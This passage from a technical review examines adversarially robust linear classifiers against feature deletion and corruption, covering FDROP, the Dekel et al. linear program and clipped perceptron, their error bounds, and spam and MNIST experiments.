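With ordinary methods for the blocks, this takes time on the order of m·d³ and memory on the order of m·d². However, the multipliers α_ij of one example interact only through λ_i and the constraint that contains their sum. Each block is therefore a sparse matrix plus a correction built from a single vector, and the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula solves such a system in time proportional to d. Step 2 requires d + 1 of these solutions per example, so each iteration takes on the order of m·d² operations, with memory on the order of m·d.

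One iteration on 10,000 images of 784 pixels takes about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations, based on the operation counts in the article's appendix. Without the shortcut inside the blocks, it would take about 76 times as many.

Both estimates assume more examples than features, but the email data set has 4,000 emails as examples and 206,908 words as features. The equations in step 3 would form a matrix with 43 billion entries and take up about 340 gigabytes, not including the email data.

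The same elimination would work for FDROP's quadratic program, because its examples are also connected only through the weights and the bias. An interior-point method could therefore use far fewer than the (md)³ operations estimated in the *Dataset Shift* chapter, but the number would still grow with d², which would rule the method out for the spam data.

### A perceptron with clipped weights

The second algorithm of Dekel and colleagues avoids large systems of equations altogether. It treats training as an online problem, in which examples arrive one at a time and the classifier has to predict each label before seeing it. The algorithm starts with all weights and the bias at zero, and handles each example as follows:

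1. The adversary hides a set of features with a total value of at most N, choosing the set that causes the largest loss.
2. If the loss is zero, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm adds τ·y·x_j to the weight of each visible feature j and τ·y to the bias. The weights of hidden features stay the same.
4. It clips the results to the range from −B to B, so a weight that has passed one of these limits returns to it.

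The step size is τ = B·√((d + 1)/(2m)), which gives the best loss bound. The algorithm uses the loss from the linear program, where the required margin is V(J)/P for a surviving set J. This loss can be positive even when the prediction is right, so the algorithm updates more often than the classic perceptron does.

As in the linear program, hiding a feature benefits the adversary only if the feature's contribution per unit of value exceeds the threshold 1/P. All contributions are zero at the start, so the adversary hides nothing and the first update is an ordinary perceptron step on the complete example.

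Suppose four features have value 1, N = 2 and P = 2, so this threshold is 0.5. Let B = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, with current weights (0.7, 0.6, 0.75, −0.1) and zero bias. The next example is x = (1, 1, 0.5, −1) with label +1. The features contribute 0.7, 0.6, 0.375 and 0.1 to the margin, so the adversary hides the first two. The remaining margin is 0.475 and the loss is 0.525. The update raises the third weight to 0.85, but clipping reduces it to 0.8. The fourth weight becomes −0.3 and the bias becomes 0.2. With the same two features hidden, the margin is now 0.9.

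Unlike FDROP's subgradient step, this update does not shrink the weights of the hidden features, so only clipping limits their size. The procedure is in effect a stochastic subgradient method for the linear program's objective, with a constant step size and a limit on each weight instead of a penalty.

After one pass through the data, the algorithm returns the average of the m weight vectors it used for its predictions, along with the average bias. Returning only the last vector would make the result depend heavily on the final few examples. The average also stays within the weight bound, and Dekel and colleagues can derive an error guarantee for it from a bound on the losses during the pass.

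When features have unequal values, finding the worst set to hide is again the knapsack problem. The experiments use a greedy adversary, which considers features in the same order as the linear program's relaxed adversary but takes only whole features that have a positive contribution and still fit the budget. It can miss the worst set, so a classifier trained against it may face a somewhat stronger adversary at test time.

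### Memory, time and ease of implementation

The table compares the methods for m examples with d features. It leaves out the logarithmic factor that sorting can add.

| Method | Time | Working memory | What the user has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quadratic solver for FDROP | up to (md)³ per iteration | up to (md)² | the program itself |
| Bundle method for FDROP | md per iteration, usually up to a few hundred iterations | the data plus d per stored plane | the adversary, a subgradient and a call to a small solver |
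| Stochastic subgradient method for FDROP | d per example, usually several passes | d | a short loop |
| Interior-point method for the linear program | md² per iteration, about 100 iterations | md | specialised linear algebra |
| Clipped perceptron | d per example, one pass | d | a short loop |

Dekel and colleagues needed a server with 16 gigabytes of memory to run their interior-point solver on MNIST. The perceptron reads one example at a time, so its memory use does not grow with the training set. They judged it more practical than the linear program for this reason and because it is simpler to implement, although the linear program seemed more accurate when features were deleted. Ordinary laptops now have 16 gigabytes of memory, but the linear program still grows with d², which matters most for text, where d is largest.

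The perceptron makes only one pass over the data, which is a drawback when data are scarce. With 50 training examples, it makes at most 50 updates. In 2008, Dekel and colleagues left it out of their experiment with training sets of that size because it offered little advantage. Its step size also depends on the number of training examples, m, so the designer has to know m in advance.

The designer usually has to train the classifier several times to try different values of the deletion budget and of C or B. The bundle method can save some of this computation. Its planes describe the loss without the factor C, so they remain valid when C changes. If the adversary may delete at most K features, the planes also remain valid for any larger K, because increasing K never lowers the loss. A designer who tries the budgets in increasing order can therefore start each run with all the planes from the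 previous one.

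## Error guarantees on new data

A classifier may withstand every allowed deletion on its training emails and still fail on new ones. Ordinary learning theory limits this risk when the training and new examples are independent draws from the same distribution. That condition fails here because the adversary sets features to zero only in the new inputs, and chooses them after seeing w. Globerson and Roweis gave no guarantee for FDROP, but Dekel and colleagues proved one for each of their two algorithms.

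### Putting the adversary into the loss

Treating the adversary's move as part of the loss rather than part of the data avoids the problem. The loss of w on an intact example is then the largest loss that any allowed deletion can cause. For a fixed w, this loss depends only on the intact example, and intact examples have the same distribution before and after training. The average worst-case loss on the training set therefore approaches the expected worst-case loss on new examples as m grows.

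Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) turned this idea into a general lemma in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They replace each classifier with a "corrupted" version that gives a third answer, which always counts as wrong, on any input where the adversary can change the prediction. The original classifier's error under attack equals the corrupted version's error without an attack.

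The learner chooses w after seeing the training set, so a guarantee has to hold for all candidate classifiers at once. The number of examples this takes depends on how varied the corrupted classifiers are. A common measure of variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Cullina and colleagues show that corruption can raise or lower the VC dimension. For linear classifiers with a bias, it stays at d + 1 if the adversary can shift every input by any vector in the same convex, symmetric set. This result does not cover deletion, because the changes a deleting adversary can make depend on the input's features.

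### The bound for the linear program

Dekel and colleagues use margins instead of the VC dimension. They assume that every feature lies between −1 and 1, that there is no bias, and that every feature value v_j is positive. Say that w fails an example at level γ if the adversary can leave a set J of surviving features with

y · Σ_{j in J} w_j·x_j < γ·V(J)/P,

where V(J) is the total value of J and P is the smallest total value that can survive. A failure at level 0 is a misclassification, apart from ties at a score of exactly zero. A failure at level 1 is a positive loss in the linear program. Write E_γ(w) for the probability that w fails a new example at level γ, and Ê_γ(w) for the share of training examples that it fails at that level.

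Theorem 2 of the journal article fixes γ ≥ 0, κ > 0 and δ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every w with weights between −B and B satisfies

E_γ(w) ≤ the largest ε for which KL(Ê_{γ+κ}(w) ‖ ε) ≤ β/(m − 1),

where

β = ln(m/δ) + Σ_j ln max(4PB/(κ·v_j), 1).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are: KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The theorem also has a weaker form that is easier to read:

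E_γ(w) ≤ Ê_{γ+κ}(w) + √(2·Ê_{γ+κ}(w)·β/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1).

Setting γ = 0 gives an upper bound on the share of new examples that the adversary can make w misclassify. The bound requires w to reach an extra margin κ on the training examples.

Dekel and colleagues' proof builds on McAllester's PAC-Bayesian theorem, which concerns classifiers picked at random. The learner fixes a distribution over classifiers, the prior, before seeing the data and may choose another, the posterior, afterwards. The theorem limits the gap between the average training error and the average true error of a classifier drawn from the posterior. The limit is looser when the posterior is further from the prior.

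1. The prior is uniform over the box of all allowed weights, from −B to B in each coordinate.
2. The posterior is uniform over a small box around w. It extends κ·v_j/(2P) to either side of w_j and stops at the edge of the large box.
3. Because |x_j| ≤ 1, moving from w to another point w′ in the small box changes the contribution of feature j by at most κ·v_j/(2P). The total over any surviving set J changes by at most κ·V(J)/(2P), which is half of κ on the scale of levels. So if w fails an example at level γ, every w′ in the box fails it at level γ + κ/2, and if any w′ does that, w fails it at level γ + κ.
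4. The failure rate of a random w′ therefore lies between two failure rates of w itself, both on the training set and on new data. This turns McAllester's statement about random classifiers into one about w.
5. Both distributions are uniform, so the divergence between them is the logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes. The large box has width 2B in each coordinate. The small box has width at least κ·v_j/(2P), even when w_j sits at the edge, unless it already spans the large one. The ratio is at most 4PB/(κ·v_j) per feature, which gives the sum in β.

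The weight bound B sets the size of the large box in steps 1 and 5. Dekel and colleagues remark that the L∞ norm is the most natural choice here, because a change of fixed size in each weight matches a required margin that grows with V(J), which gives the constraint some theoretical support.

### What the bound gives in numbers

For the spam data with 57 features of value 1, setting N = 10, B = κ = 1, m = 4,000 and δ = 0.05 gives P = 47. Each feature then adds ln 188 ≈ 5.24 to β, whose total is about 310. If the linear program reaches zero training loss, the weaker form limits the error to 0.155, and the KL form reduces to 1 − exp(−β/(m − 1)), which is about 0.075. So with 95% confidence, an adversary with ten deletions can defeat the filter on at most 7.5% of new emails. If the filter fails on 5% of the training emails at level 1, the KL form rises to about 0.18.

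For digit images with 784 pixels of equal value and N = 50, β is about 6,270. The weaker form exceeds 1, and so gives no information, until m passes roughly 12,500, most of the 14,000 or so images of one pair of MNIST digits. The KL form is always below 1. It falls below 0.5, the error of a coin flip, at about 9,050 images and reaches 0.39 at 12,500.

Only the ratio of B to κ matters, since scaling all weights, B and κ by the same factor changes nothing. At least P features of value 1 survive, and each contributes at most B, so a training example can reach level κ only if B is at least κ/P. The table gives the KL form for zero training failures at level κ.

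| B/κ | Spam (d = 57, N = 10, m = 4,000) | Digits (d = 784, N = 50, m = 12,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| 1/P, the smallest possible | 0.022 | 0.084 |

The last row is not achievable in practice, because every surviving feature would have to contribute the full B on every training example. But the table shows that the guarantee improves when contributions are spread across many features. Unequal feature values weaken the guarantee. For a fixed total value and budget, the sum in β is smallest when all the v_j are equal, and a feature with a value close to zero adds a very large term.

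The designer must fix κ, B and N before seeing the data, but can try several settings by dividing δ among them. Trying ten settings raises β by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which is negligible next to 310.

A designer who only needs a bound on the error can get a better one from held-out data than from Theorem 2. When the feature values are equal, sorting finds the exact worst deletions for each held-out email. If the adversary cannot defeat a finished filter on any of 400 such emails, the worst-case error is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. Theorem 2 is more useful for showing what the error depends on. Both methods assume that new emails, before the adversary alters them, come from the same distribution as the old ones, so neither covers a change in what spammers are selling.

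### The bound for the perceptron

For the clipped perceptron, Dekel and colleagues first bound the losses it incurs while it is learning. Take any sequence of m examples in which the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1. Let w* and b* be any fixed weights and bias between −B and B. Theorem 4 states that

average loss of the perceptron ≤ average loss of (w*, b*) + B·√(2(d + 1)/m).

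Both losses are worst-case under the linear program's margin requirement. The sequence need not be random, so the theorem covers a spammer who writes each email in response to the filter's last update.

The proof follows the squared distance between the current weights and bias and (w*, b*). It starts at no more than (d + 1)·B², since the perceptron begins at zero. Suppose that on some example the perceptron has a positive loss ℓ and (w*, b*) has a loss ℓ*. The update then reduces the squared distance by at least 2τ(ℓ − ℓ*) − 2τ², where τ is the step size. Clipping cannot undo this, because w* lies inside the box and moving a weight back to the edge of the box only brings it closer. The total reduction over all m examples cannot exceed the starting distance, so the average of ℓ − ℓ* is at most

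(d + 1)·B²/(2τm) + τ.

The step size τ = B·√((d + 1)/(2m)) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is the bound. The argument assumes that the adversary hides the worst set of features. When features have unequal value and the adversary is greedy, the argument covers only the losses caused by the greedy choices.

To get a guarantee for new data, assume again that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The perceptron fixes its weights before it sees each example, so each loss is a fair test of the weights at that moment. The loss is also convex, so the averaged classifier has a loss no higher than the average of the losses of the individual classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, Corollary 2 limits its expected worst-case loss to

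the lowest expected loss in the box + (3B + φ)·√(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/m),

where φ is the total value of all features divided by P. The hinge loss is never less than the error, so this also limits the error.

Unlike Theorem 2, the corollary compares the classifier with the best one available and covers the bias, but its numerical guarantee is much weaker. The condition on the feature values limits the total contribution of all the features to the margin to at most B, so B must be larger than 1 for the classifier to keep a margin of 1 after deletion without help from the bias. For the spam data with N = 10, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 1.27, while a classifier whose weights are all zero has a loss of only 1.21. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 would require about 640,000 emails.

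Theorem 2 holds for every w in the box, whichever algorithm produced it. If the bias is zero, the theorem applies to the perceptron's averaged weights and to an FDROP classifier whose weights are all within B.

### From deletion to random corruption

Theorem 3 carries the deletion guarantee over to random corruption, in which random values between −1 and 1 with mean zero replace up to N features of the adversary's choice. If every feature has value 1, there is no bias, and

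γ ≥ B·√(2N·ln(1/ε)),

then the probability of an error on a new corrupted example is at most E_γ(w) + ε.

The proof separates the score into two parts. If w does not fail the example at level γ, the surviving features contribute at least γ to the margin, because V(J) is never below P. The corrupted features add up to N random terms, each with mean zero and between −B and B. Hoeffding's inequality says that a sum of independent terms of this kind falls to −γ or lower with probability at most

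exp(−2γ²/(N·(2B)²)) = exp(−γ²/(2N·B²)).

Setting this equal to ε and solving for γ gives the condition in the theorem.

With N = 10 and ε = 0.05, γ must be at least 7.74·B, so the 47 surviving spam features must contribute 0.16·B each on average. With N = 50 and 784 pixels, γ must be at least 17.3·B, an average of 0.024·B for each of the 734 surviving pixels. If the adversary could also choose the new values, it could lower the margin by 10·B in the first case and 50·B in the second, so randomness reduces the required margin only slightly for ten corruptions but greatly for fifty. For five or fewer corruptions, the formula requires a margin above N·B, which is enough whatever the new values are.

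Theorem 2 can provide the limit on E_γ(w), but this requires a further κ. For the digit images with m = 12,500 and κ = 10·B, if every training image passes at level 27.3·B, the limit is 0.30 and the error under random corruption is at most 0.35.

The 2008 paper by Dekel and colleagues gives the condition as γ ≥ B·√(N·ln(1/ε)/2), which is half the journal version's threshold. Each random term has a range of 2B, but the smaller threshold would be right for a range of B. With it, Hoeffding's inequality only bounds the error probability by ε^¼, or 0.47 for ε = 0.05. The 2008 condition is wrong, not just harder to prove. If ten corrupted features each add +B or −B with equal probability, it requires γ = 3.87·B for ε = 0.05, but the sum is −4·B or lower with probability 0.17, well above ε. The journal version requires 7.74·B, and the sum falls that low with probability 0.01.

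Hoeffding's inequality also requires the random values to be independent, an assumption that neither version of the paper states. It may not hold for a blood sample, where one contaminant may push all the readings the same way. If the ten terms are always equal, they add up to −10·B half the time, and only a margin above 10·B is safe.

### When the signal outgrows the noise

Dekel and colleagues argue from Theorem 3 that a classifier can withstand about as much random corruption as deletion if there are enough features and they are redundant enough. Suppose the adversary can corrupt a fixed fraction r of the features. As the number of features grows, the total contribution of the uncorrupted features grows in proportion to d, while the noise grows only like √N, so the signal eventually exceeds the noise. They say that this holds for r arbitrarily close to 1.

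The assumption becomes very demanding as r approaches 1, because the adversary removes the most helpful features first. Suppose the contributions on an example follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the adversary removes the top half, the rest average μ − 0.80σ, which is positive only if fewer than about 21% of the features point to the wrong class. If it removes the top 90%, the limit is about 4%. Adding more features of the same quality doesn't help a classifier that exceeds these limits, because the surviving total becomes more negative as d grows.

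*Binary Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* studies much weaker features, whose average signal shrinks like 1/√d so that the best possible error stays constant as features are added. If the adversary can change clearly fewer than √d features, to any values it likes, a suitable non-linear classifier does as well as it would without an attack. If it can change clearly more than √d, no classifier beats a coin flip. For 784 pixels, √d is 28. Deletion alone is enough to defeat a plain sum of the features in this model. The total signal is of order √d, and the features whose noise most favors the correct class each contribute a roughly constant amount, so removing many more than √d of them gives the sum the wrong sign. The budget a classifier can tolerate therefore depends on how much each feature reveals as well as on the number of features.

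### Newer bounds

Later work studies how many examples robust learning needs for any kind of classifier and adversary. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) extends the deletion setting to arbitrary corruptions, with at most k possible versions of each input. Its bound on the number of examples grows with k·log k, which is too large to be useful for deletion, since removing ten of 57 features already gives k ≈ 43 billion. According to *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026), a later version of the analysis reduces this factor to log k, or about 24 in this example.

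If k has no limit, minimising the worst-case training error can fail. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) constructs a class with a VC dimension of only 1 for which any learner that must return a member of the class fails, however much data it has. This cannot happen with deletion, because k is finite.

Two papers from 2026 remove the dependence on k by letting the learner return a majority vote. Montasser trains each classifier on a random resample of the data, minimizing its worst-case error on that resample. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, instead keep each training example with probability ½. If some classifier in the class withstands every attack, both methods reach an error proportional to the VC dimension divided by m, the same rate as without an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri also prove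 the best possible rate when no such classifier exists.

These results fit deletion well. For linear classifiers, Montasser's vote needs a number of training runs proportional to d. When features have equal value and some linear classifier without a bias withstands all deletions, the linear program with a large enough B finds one. But the vote is not itself a linear classifier, and the constants are large. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that when their method predicts each example from all the others, the number of examples an adversary can make it misclassify is at most 60 times the VC dimension. For 57 features, that is 3,420 out of 4,000 emails. The factor of 60 holds for every VC dimension. Solving their inequality for a VC dimension of 57 lowers the factor to about 33, for an expected error of at most 0.47. Theorem 2 gives 0.075 for the same amount of data because it can use the margin.

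The deletion papers keep the original label when an input is altered, but *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) requires the prediction to match the altered input's true class. Under this definition of robustness, the number of training examples needed for binary inputs depends on the adversary's budget, which is the number of bits it may flip.

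None of this rescues a linear classifier from sparse attacks with unlimited values. As *Robust Classification Under $\ell_0$ Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) notes, every linear classifier fails against them, so a promise to do nearly as well as the best one is worth nothing. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, therefore study truncated classifiers, which discard the K largest and K smallest products w_j·x_j and add up the rest. They show that the weights with the lowest worst-case training error have, with probability at least 1 − δ, a true worst-case error within

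c·√(d·ln(e·m·A/d)/m) + 5·√(2·ln(8/δ)/m)

of the best truncated classifier. Here c is an unspecified constant, and A is the number of ways to choose 2K features plus the number of pairs of features.

The proof reduces truncation to ordinary linear scores. Comparing the products in pairs gives their order, which determines the features that survive truncation, and the sign of the sum over those features gives the prediction. The same reduction handles the adversary's best attack, which can replace the K largest products with extremely small ones. Truncation then discards those and the next K largest, leaving the sum of the d − 2K smallest original products. The signs of these comparisons and sums come from A linear scores per example, and the number of sign patterns these scores can produce grows only polynomially with m.

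The bound holds for any data distribution, but ln A grows roughly in proportion to K. With 57 features, K = 10, 4,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the two terms sum to about 1 even if c is 1.

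## What the experiments found

The experiments changed the test data in different ways. Some deleted features at random, some deleted one or two features chosen in advance, and others used a simulated adversary. In one spam task, no features were deleted, but the test emails came from inboxes that weren't in the training data. These differences matter because FDROP trains against an adversary, but Globerson and Roweis tested it mostly on random deletions.

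### Random deletion

Globerson and Roweis trained FDROP and a linear SVM on pairs of MNIST digits, with only 50 images of each digit. They used the twelve pairs, such as 4 and 9, on which an SVM's error rate exceeded 5%. They trained both classifiers on intact images, then deleted up to 150 randomly chosen pixels from each of 300 test images. They repeated the procedure with 20 random subsets of the data.

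FDROP's error rose more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted. The K that gave the highest accuracy increased with the number of deleted pixels, but it stayed between about 10 and 20, far below the 150 pixels deleted in the hardest test. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted, the best K was 25.

This gap is expected, because a random deletion does much less damage than a worst-case one. Dekel and colleagues, who followed the same protocol in 2008, describe it as deleting only nonzero features. An MNIST digit has about 150 non-blank pixels. Suppose 90 of them each add 0.1 to the margin and the other 60 each subtract 0.1, for a margin of 3. Deleting 50 at random removes a third of each group on average, which lowers the margin to 2. An adversary can do the same by deleting only 10 of the helpful pixels. In these tests, K is therefore better treated as a setting to tune than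 as an estimate of how many features will be missing.

Globerson and Roweis tuned K and the loss weight C on 200 held-out images with as many pixels deleted as in the test images. They tuned the SVM on the same images, so the comparison was fair. However, they had argued for the worst-case approach because designers rarely know how features will disappear. In this experiment the designer knew how many pixels would disappear and that they would be chosen at random, and had labelled examples of the result. FDROP with K = 0 is an ordinary SVM, so a designer who can tune K on such examples should rarely do worse with FDROP than with the SVM. The remaining risk is an unlucky choice of K, since an error rate of 15% measured on 200 images has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

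The later chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues gives another reason for its recommendation to choose K by validation. Worst-case training, it says, may reduce accuracy if no features disappear or if the training set is large enough to make the extra robustness unnecessary. Validation can then select K = 0, and in the chapter's experiments it selected lower values when fewer features were missing. This method cannot prepare a classifier for deletions if all the validation data are intact, because validation then favors a larger K only if it improves accuracy on intact inputs.

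Globerson and Roweis ran the same kind of test on two collections of email, using 50 emails for training, 200 for tuning and 300 for testing. One was the public spam data set, with 57 features, and the other was 5,000 emails from one of the researchers' personal mailboxes, with 185 features. With so few training emails, FDROP was more accurate than the SVM on the public data even when no features were missing. They suggest that either the emails had changed over time or the SVM had overfitted by learning accidental patterns in its few training examples. Overfitting is more likely if they drew the training and test emails at random from the same collection, as they did with the digits.

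Teo and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained digit classifiers to handle small shifts, rotations and changes of size. They trained non-linear SVMs on 10 to 50 images per digit and tested them on the unaltered MNIST test images. Training on the worst alteration of each image gave clearly higher accuracy than training on the originals alone, but so did adding every altered copy to the training set. The benefit came from knowing which changes are harmless and did not depend on concentrating on the worst ones.

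On the personal mailbox, FDROP did better than the SVM up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, the error of both classifiers approached 40%, the same as labeling every email legitimate, since 40% of the collection was spam. Deleting 20 features drawn from all 185 would have removed only 11% of an email's words on average. The rise in error makes more sense if the experimenters deleted only words that were present, as Dekel and Shamir describe, because a short email would then have few informative words left.

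Dekel and colleagues used the same protocol in 2008 to compare their linear program with FDROP on the public spam data and on distinguishing the digits 4 and 7. They report that the linear program clearly and substantially outperformed both FDROP and the SVM. They took FDROP's error rates from the 2006 paper instead of running it themselves, so the methods may have been trained on different examples. With 50 examples, the choice of training set can affect the error considerably.

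### Losing the best features

Both groups also built artificial data in which the most useful features disappear. Globerson and Roweis gave each example 20 features. A logistic model assigns the label by turning a weighted sum of the features into a probability, with a weight of 5 for the first feature and −2 for each of the others. They trained FDROP with K = 1. At test time, they deleted the first feature with some probability and kept the rest.

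As the probability of deletion increased from 0 to 1, the SVM's error rose, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. During training, the FDROP adversary deleted the first feature from every example where that feature was 1 and the label was +1, so the classifier was trained for the deletion it later faced. The experimenters always deleted the same feature, so only whether it was deleted was random, and the training budget of one deletion matched the test exactly.

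Dekel and colleagues tested a more extreme loss of features. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, labelled them with a linear rule and then flipped each label with probability 0.2. They then added two features that were exact copies of the final label. They used half of the examples for training. In the linear program, they assigned a value of 10 to each label copy and 1 to each other feature.

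| Features deleted from the test set | SVM error | Linear program error (N = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect feature | 0 | 0 |
| Both perfect features | 0.477 | 0.22 |

The SVM still works after the first deletion because its penalty on squared weights is smallest when two identical features share the weight equally. When both are deleted, it has very little weight on anything else, and its error is close to 0.5, the same as random guessing. The best possible error is about 0.2, because the 20 ordinary features cannot predict which labels the experimenters flipped.

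A budget of N = 20 is just enough for the adversary to delete both perfect features, so the linear program has to find weights that work with the 20 ordinary features alone. With a smaller budget, the adversary could delete only one of the perfect features. The other would still predict every label, so the full program would not need weights that work without both. The experiment shows that the method works when the designer expects particular features to be deleted and sets the budget to match, but a designer who knew this could also have trained an SVM without the two features.

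### Mail from an unfamiliar inbox

The most convincing result for FDROP comes from a task in which the experimenters deleted no features. The task is from a 2006 spam filtering contest held by ECML-PKDD, a European machine learning conference. An email provider wants to filter each user's mail without asking the user to label any of it. Bickel (2006) explained in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006* that the provider therefore has to train the filter on other sources, such as newsgroup messages and mail sent to addresses that exist only to attract spam.

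The main task supplied 4,000 labelled emails for training and 7,500 emails from three users' inboxes for testing, with equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails. Participants could tune their methods on a separate set of 4,000 labelled training emails and 2,500 test emails. Pfahringer's *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* reports how much error rates rose on this tuning data when the inbox changed. An SVM misclassified 0.95% of emails in cross-validation on the training mail, but 20.56% in the other inbox. The error rate of naive Bayes rose from 3.1% to 51.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Pfahringer suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on words that were useful in one mailbox but not in the other, which is the problem FDROP aims to prevent.

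Teo and colleagues ran FDROP and FSCALE on the main task in 2007, and the *Dataset Shift* chapter repeated the test with FDROP in 2008. Both studies chose the parameters on the tuning data, where the test emails also came from an unfamiliar inbox. The table reports accuracy and AUC, the probability that the filter scores a random spam email higher than a random legitimate one.

| Method | Accuracy, 2007 | AUC, 2007 | Accuracy, 2008 | AUC, 2008 |
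|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.75% | 83.63% | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP, K = 14 | 81.73% | 87.79% | 86.63% | 94.03% |
| FSCALE, K = 10, factors 0.5 to 8 | 83.71% | 89.14% | not reported | not reported |

In the 2008 test, FDROP misclassified about 1,000 emails, compared with about 1,710 for the SVM. Both ended up with the same loss weight, C = 1.25, so they differed only in the 14 deletions FDROP allowed the adversary. That is a small number, since most of the emails contain a few hundred different words.

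The two tests used differently prepared emails. For the 2008 chapter, each email was represented only by which words it contained, then scaled to unit length. FDROP's accuracy was 4.9 points higher than in 2007, more than twice FSCALE's 2-point lead over FDROP in the earlier test. FSCALE may be even better with the new preparation, but neither publication includes that test.

Teo and colleagues also used McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the emails that only one of them classifies correctly. The probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference between the SVM and either robust method was below 10⁻³². The test assumes that the 7,500 emails are independent, although they come from only three people. The robust methods were almost certainly better on these inboxes, but three inboxes are a small sample of users. Teo and colleagues do not report a test comparing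 FSCALE with FDROP.

The task was smaller than its vocabulary of 206,908 words suggests. In *A Two-Pass Statistical Approach for Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering*, Junejo, Yousaf and Karim counted 41,675 different words in the training emails. The SVM and FDROP both build their weights from the training examples, so they give every other word a weight of zero.

Junejo and colleagues won the contest's performance award with a filter based on word counts, and their results help put FDROP's in context. Their filter labels a user's emails with a model built from the training data, then builds a new model from those guessed labels and uses it to reclassify the emails.

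| Filter | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FDROP, 2008 | 86.63% | 94.03% |
| Word counts, before adapting to the inbox | 85.29% | 92.18% |
| Word counts, after adapting to the inbox | 96.22% | 99.02% |

Junejo and colleagues chose the settings for these two rows on the test inboxes, which favors their filter. With settings from the tuning data, the adapted filter still reached an accuracy of 93.50% and an AUC of 98.75%. The version they entered in the contest had an AUC of 95.39%. FDROP thus came close to the winning entry without using any of the users' mail, but using unlabelled mail from the inbox itself helped much more than preparing for the worst case.

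For each test email, Pfahringer's method removes from the training data every word that the email does not contain, then trains a new classifier on what remains. This improved the estimated accuracy, and Pfahringer based the contest entry on it. Unlike FDROP, which uses a single set of weights, this method adapts the classifier to the words in each email, but it took about 90 minutes to process an inbox of 2,500 emails on an ordinary computer of the time.

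### Deletion by a simulated adversary

In 2008, Dekel and colleagues became the first to test the methods against deletions chosen to do damage. They simulated the greedy adversary, which deletes features in order of their contribution per unit of value. They used the public spam data and the digits 4 and 7, and trained on most of the data rather than on 50 examples as before. Their linear program and perceptron both had lower error than the SVM. The linear program did as well as the perceptron or better, even though they had to train it on separate chunks of the data. They did not include FDROP in this comparison.

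The tests required a value for each feature. Dekel and colleagues used a heuristic based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For feature j, they set

v_j = (1/Z) · max over c of I([x_j > c]; y),

where [x_j > c] records whether the feature exceeds a threshold c, I is its mutual information with the label y, and Z scales the values so that they add up to d. The average value is therefore 1.

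Suppose half of the training emails are spam. A word found in 60% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail has 0.21 bits of mutual information with the label, while a word found in 40% of the spam and 10% of the legitimate mail has 0.09 bits, so deleting the first word uses more than twice as much of the budget. A corner pixel that is blank in every image has a value of zero, so deleting it uses none of the budget and has no effect. The heuristic scores each feature separately, so two neighboring pixels that carry the same information both get a high value.

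On the spam data, most values were similar, and Dekel and colleagues found little difference between using them and setting every value to 1. The choice mattered much more on MNIST. With equal values, an adversary with even a small budget ruined every classifier they tried, including FDROP.

If all pixels have equal value, a budget of 50 is only 6% of the total value of a 784-pixel image, but it is enough to delete a third of the non-blank pixels, and the adversary deletes the ones that best support the true digit. In the earlier example with 90 helpful and 60 harmful pixels, 30 worst-case deletions reduce the margin from 3 to zero. The helpful pixels in that example all contribute equally, and fewer deletions would be enough if a few contributed much more than the rest. Training can spread the weight across pixels, but it cannot create differences between a 4 and a 7 in places where the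 two digits look the same. Globerson and Roweis published images in which a "five" resembled a "three" after 50 worst-case deletions, which suggests that much of the relevant information is gone by then.

Given this failure, the first MNIST experiment shows only that FDROP trained with K between 10 and 20 withstood random deletions better than the SVM did, not that it withstands that many worst-case deletions.

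Mutual-information values help by making informative pixels count for more against the adversary's deletion limit. If 100 pixels held half of the total value of 784, each would have a value of about 3.9, and an adversary limited to a total value of 50 could delete only twelve of them. Dekel and colleagues' later MNIST results therefore assume that the designer has protected the important pixels, and they do not apply to an adversary who can delete any pixel as easily as any other.

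### The comparison on four data sets

For the journal article, Dekel and colleagues ran the stochastic version of FDROP themselves and tested all the methods against the greedy adversary. The adversary deleted the features it chose in half of the tests, and in the other half it replaced them with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the original feature. They used ten random splits into training and test data, and tested all 45 pairs of digits in each of the two digit datasets.

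| Data set | Examples | Features | New methods, after deletion | New methods, after corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 10 | better than the SVM, level with FDROP | no clear difference between any methods |
| Spam | 4,601 | 57 | better than the SVM, level with FDROP | better than the SVM, level with FDROP |
| USPS digits | 9,298 | 256 | better than both | better than both |
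| MNIST digits | 70,000 | 784 | better than both | better than both |

Corruption of the breast cancer data was the only case in which no method helped. The data has ten features, so noise in even a few of them can outweigh the rest, and the results varied too much between splits to tell the methods apart. The linear program seemed more accurate than the perceptron after deletion but less accurate after corruption.

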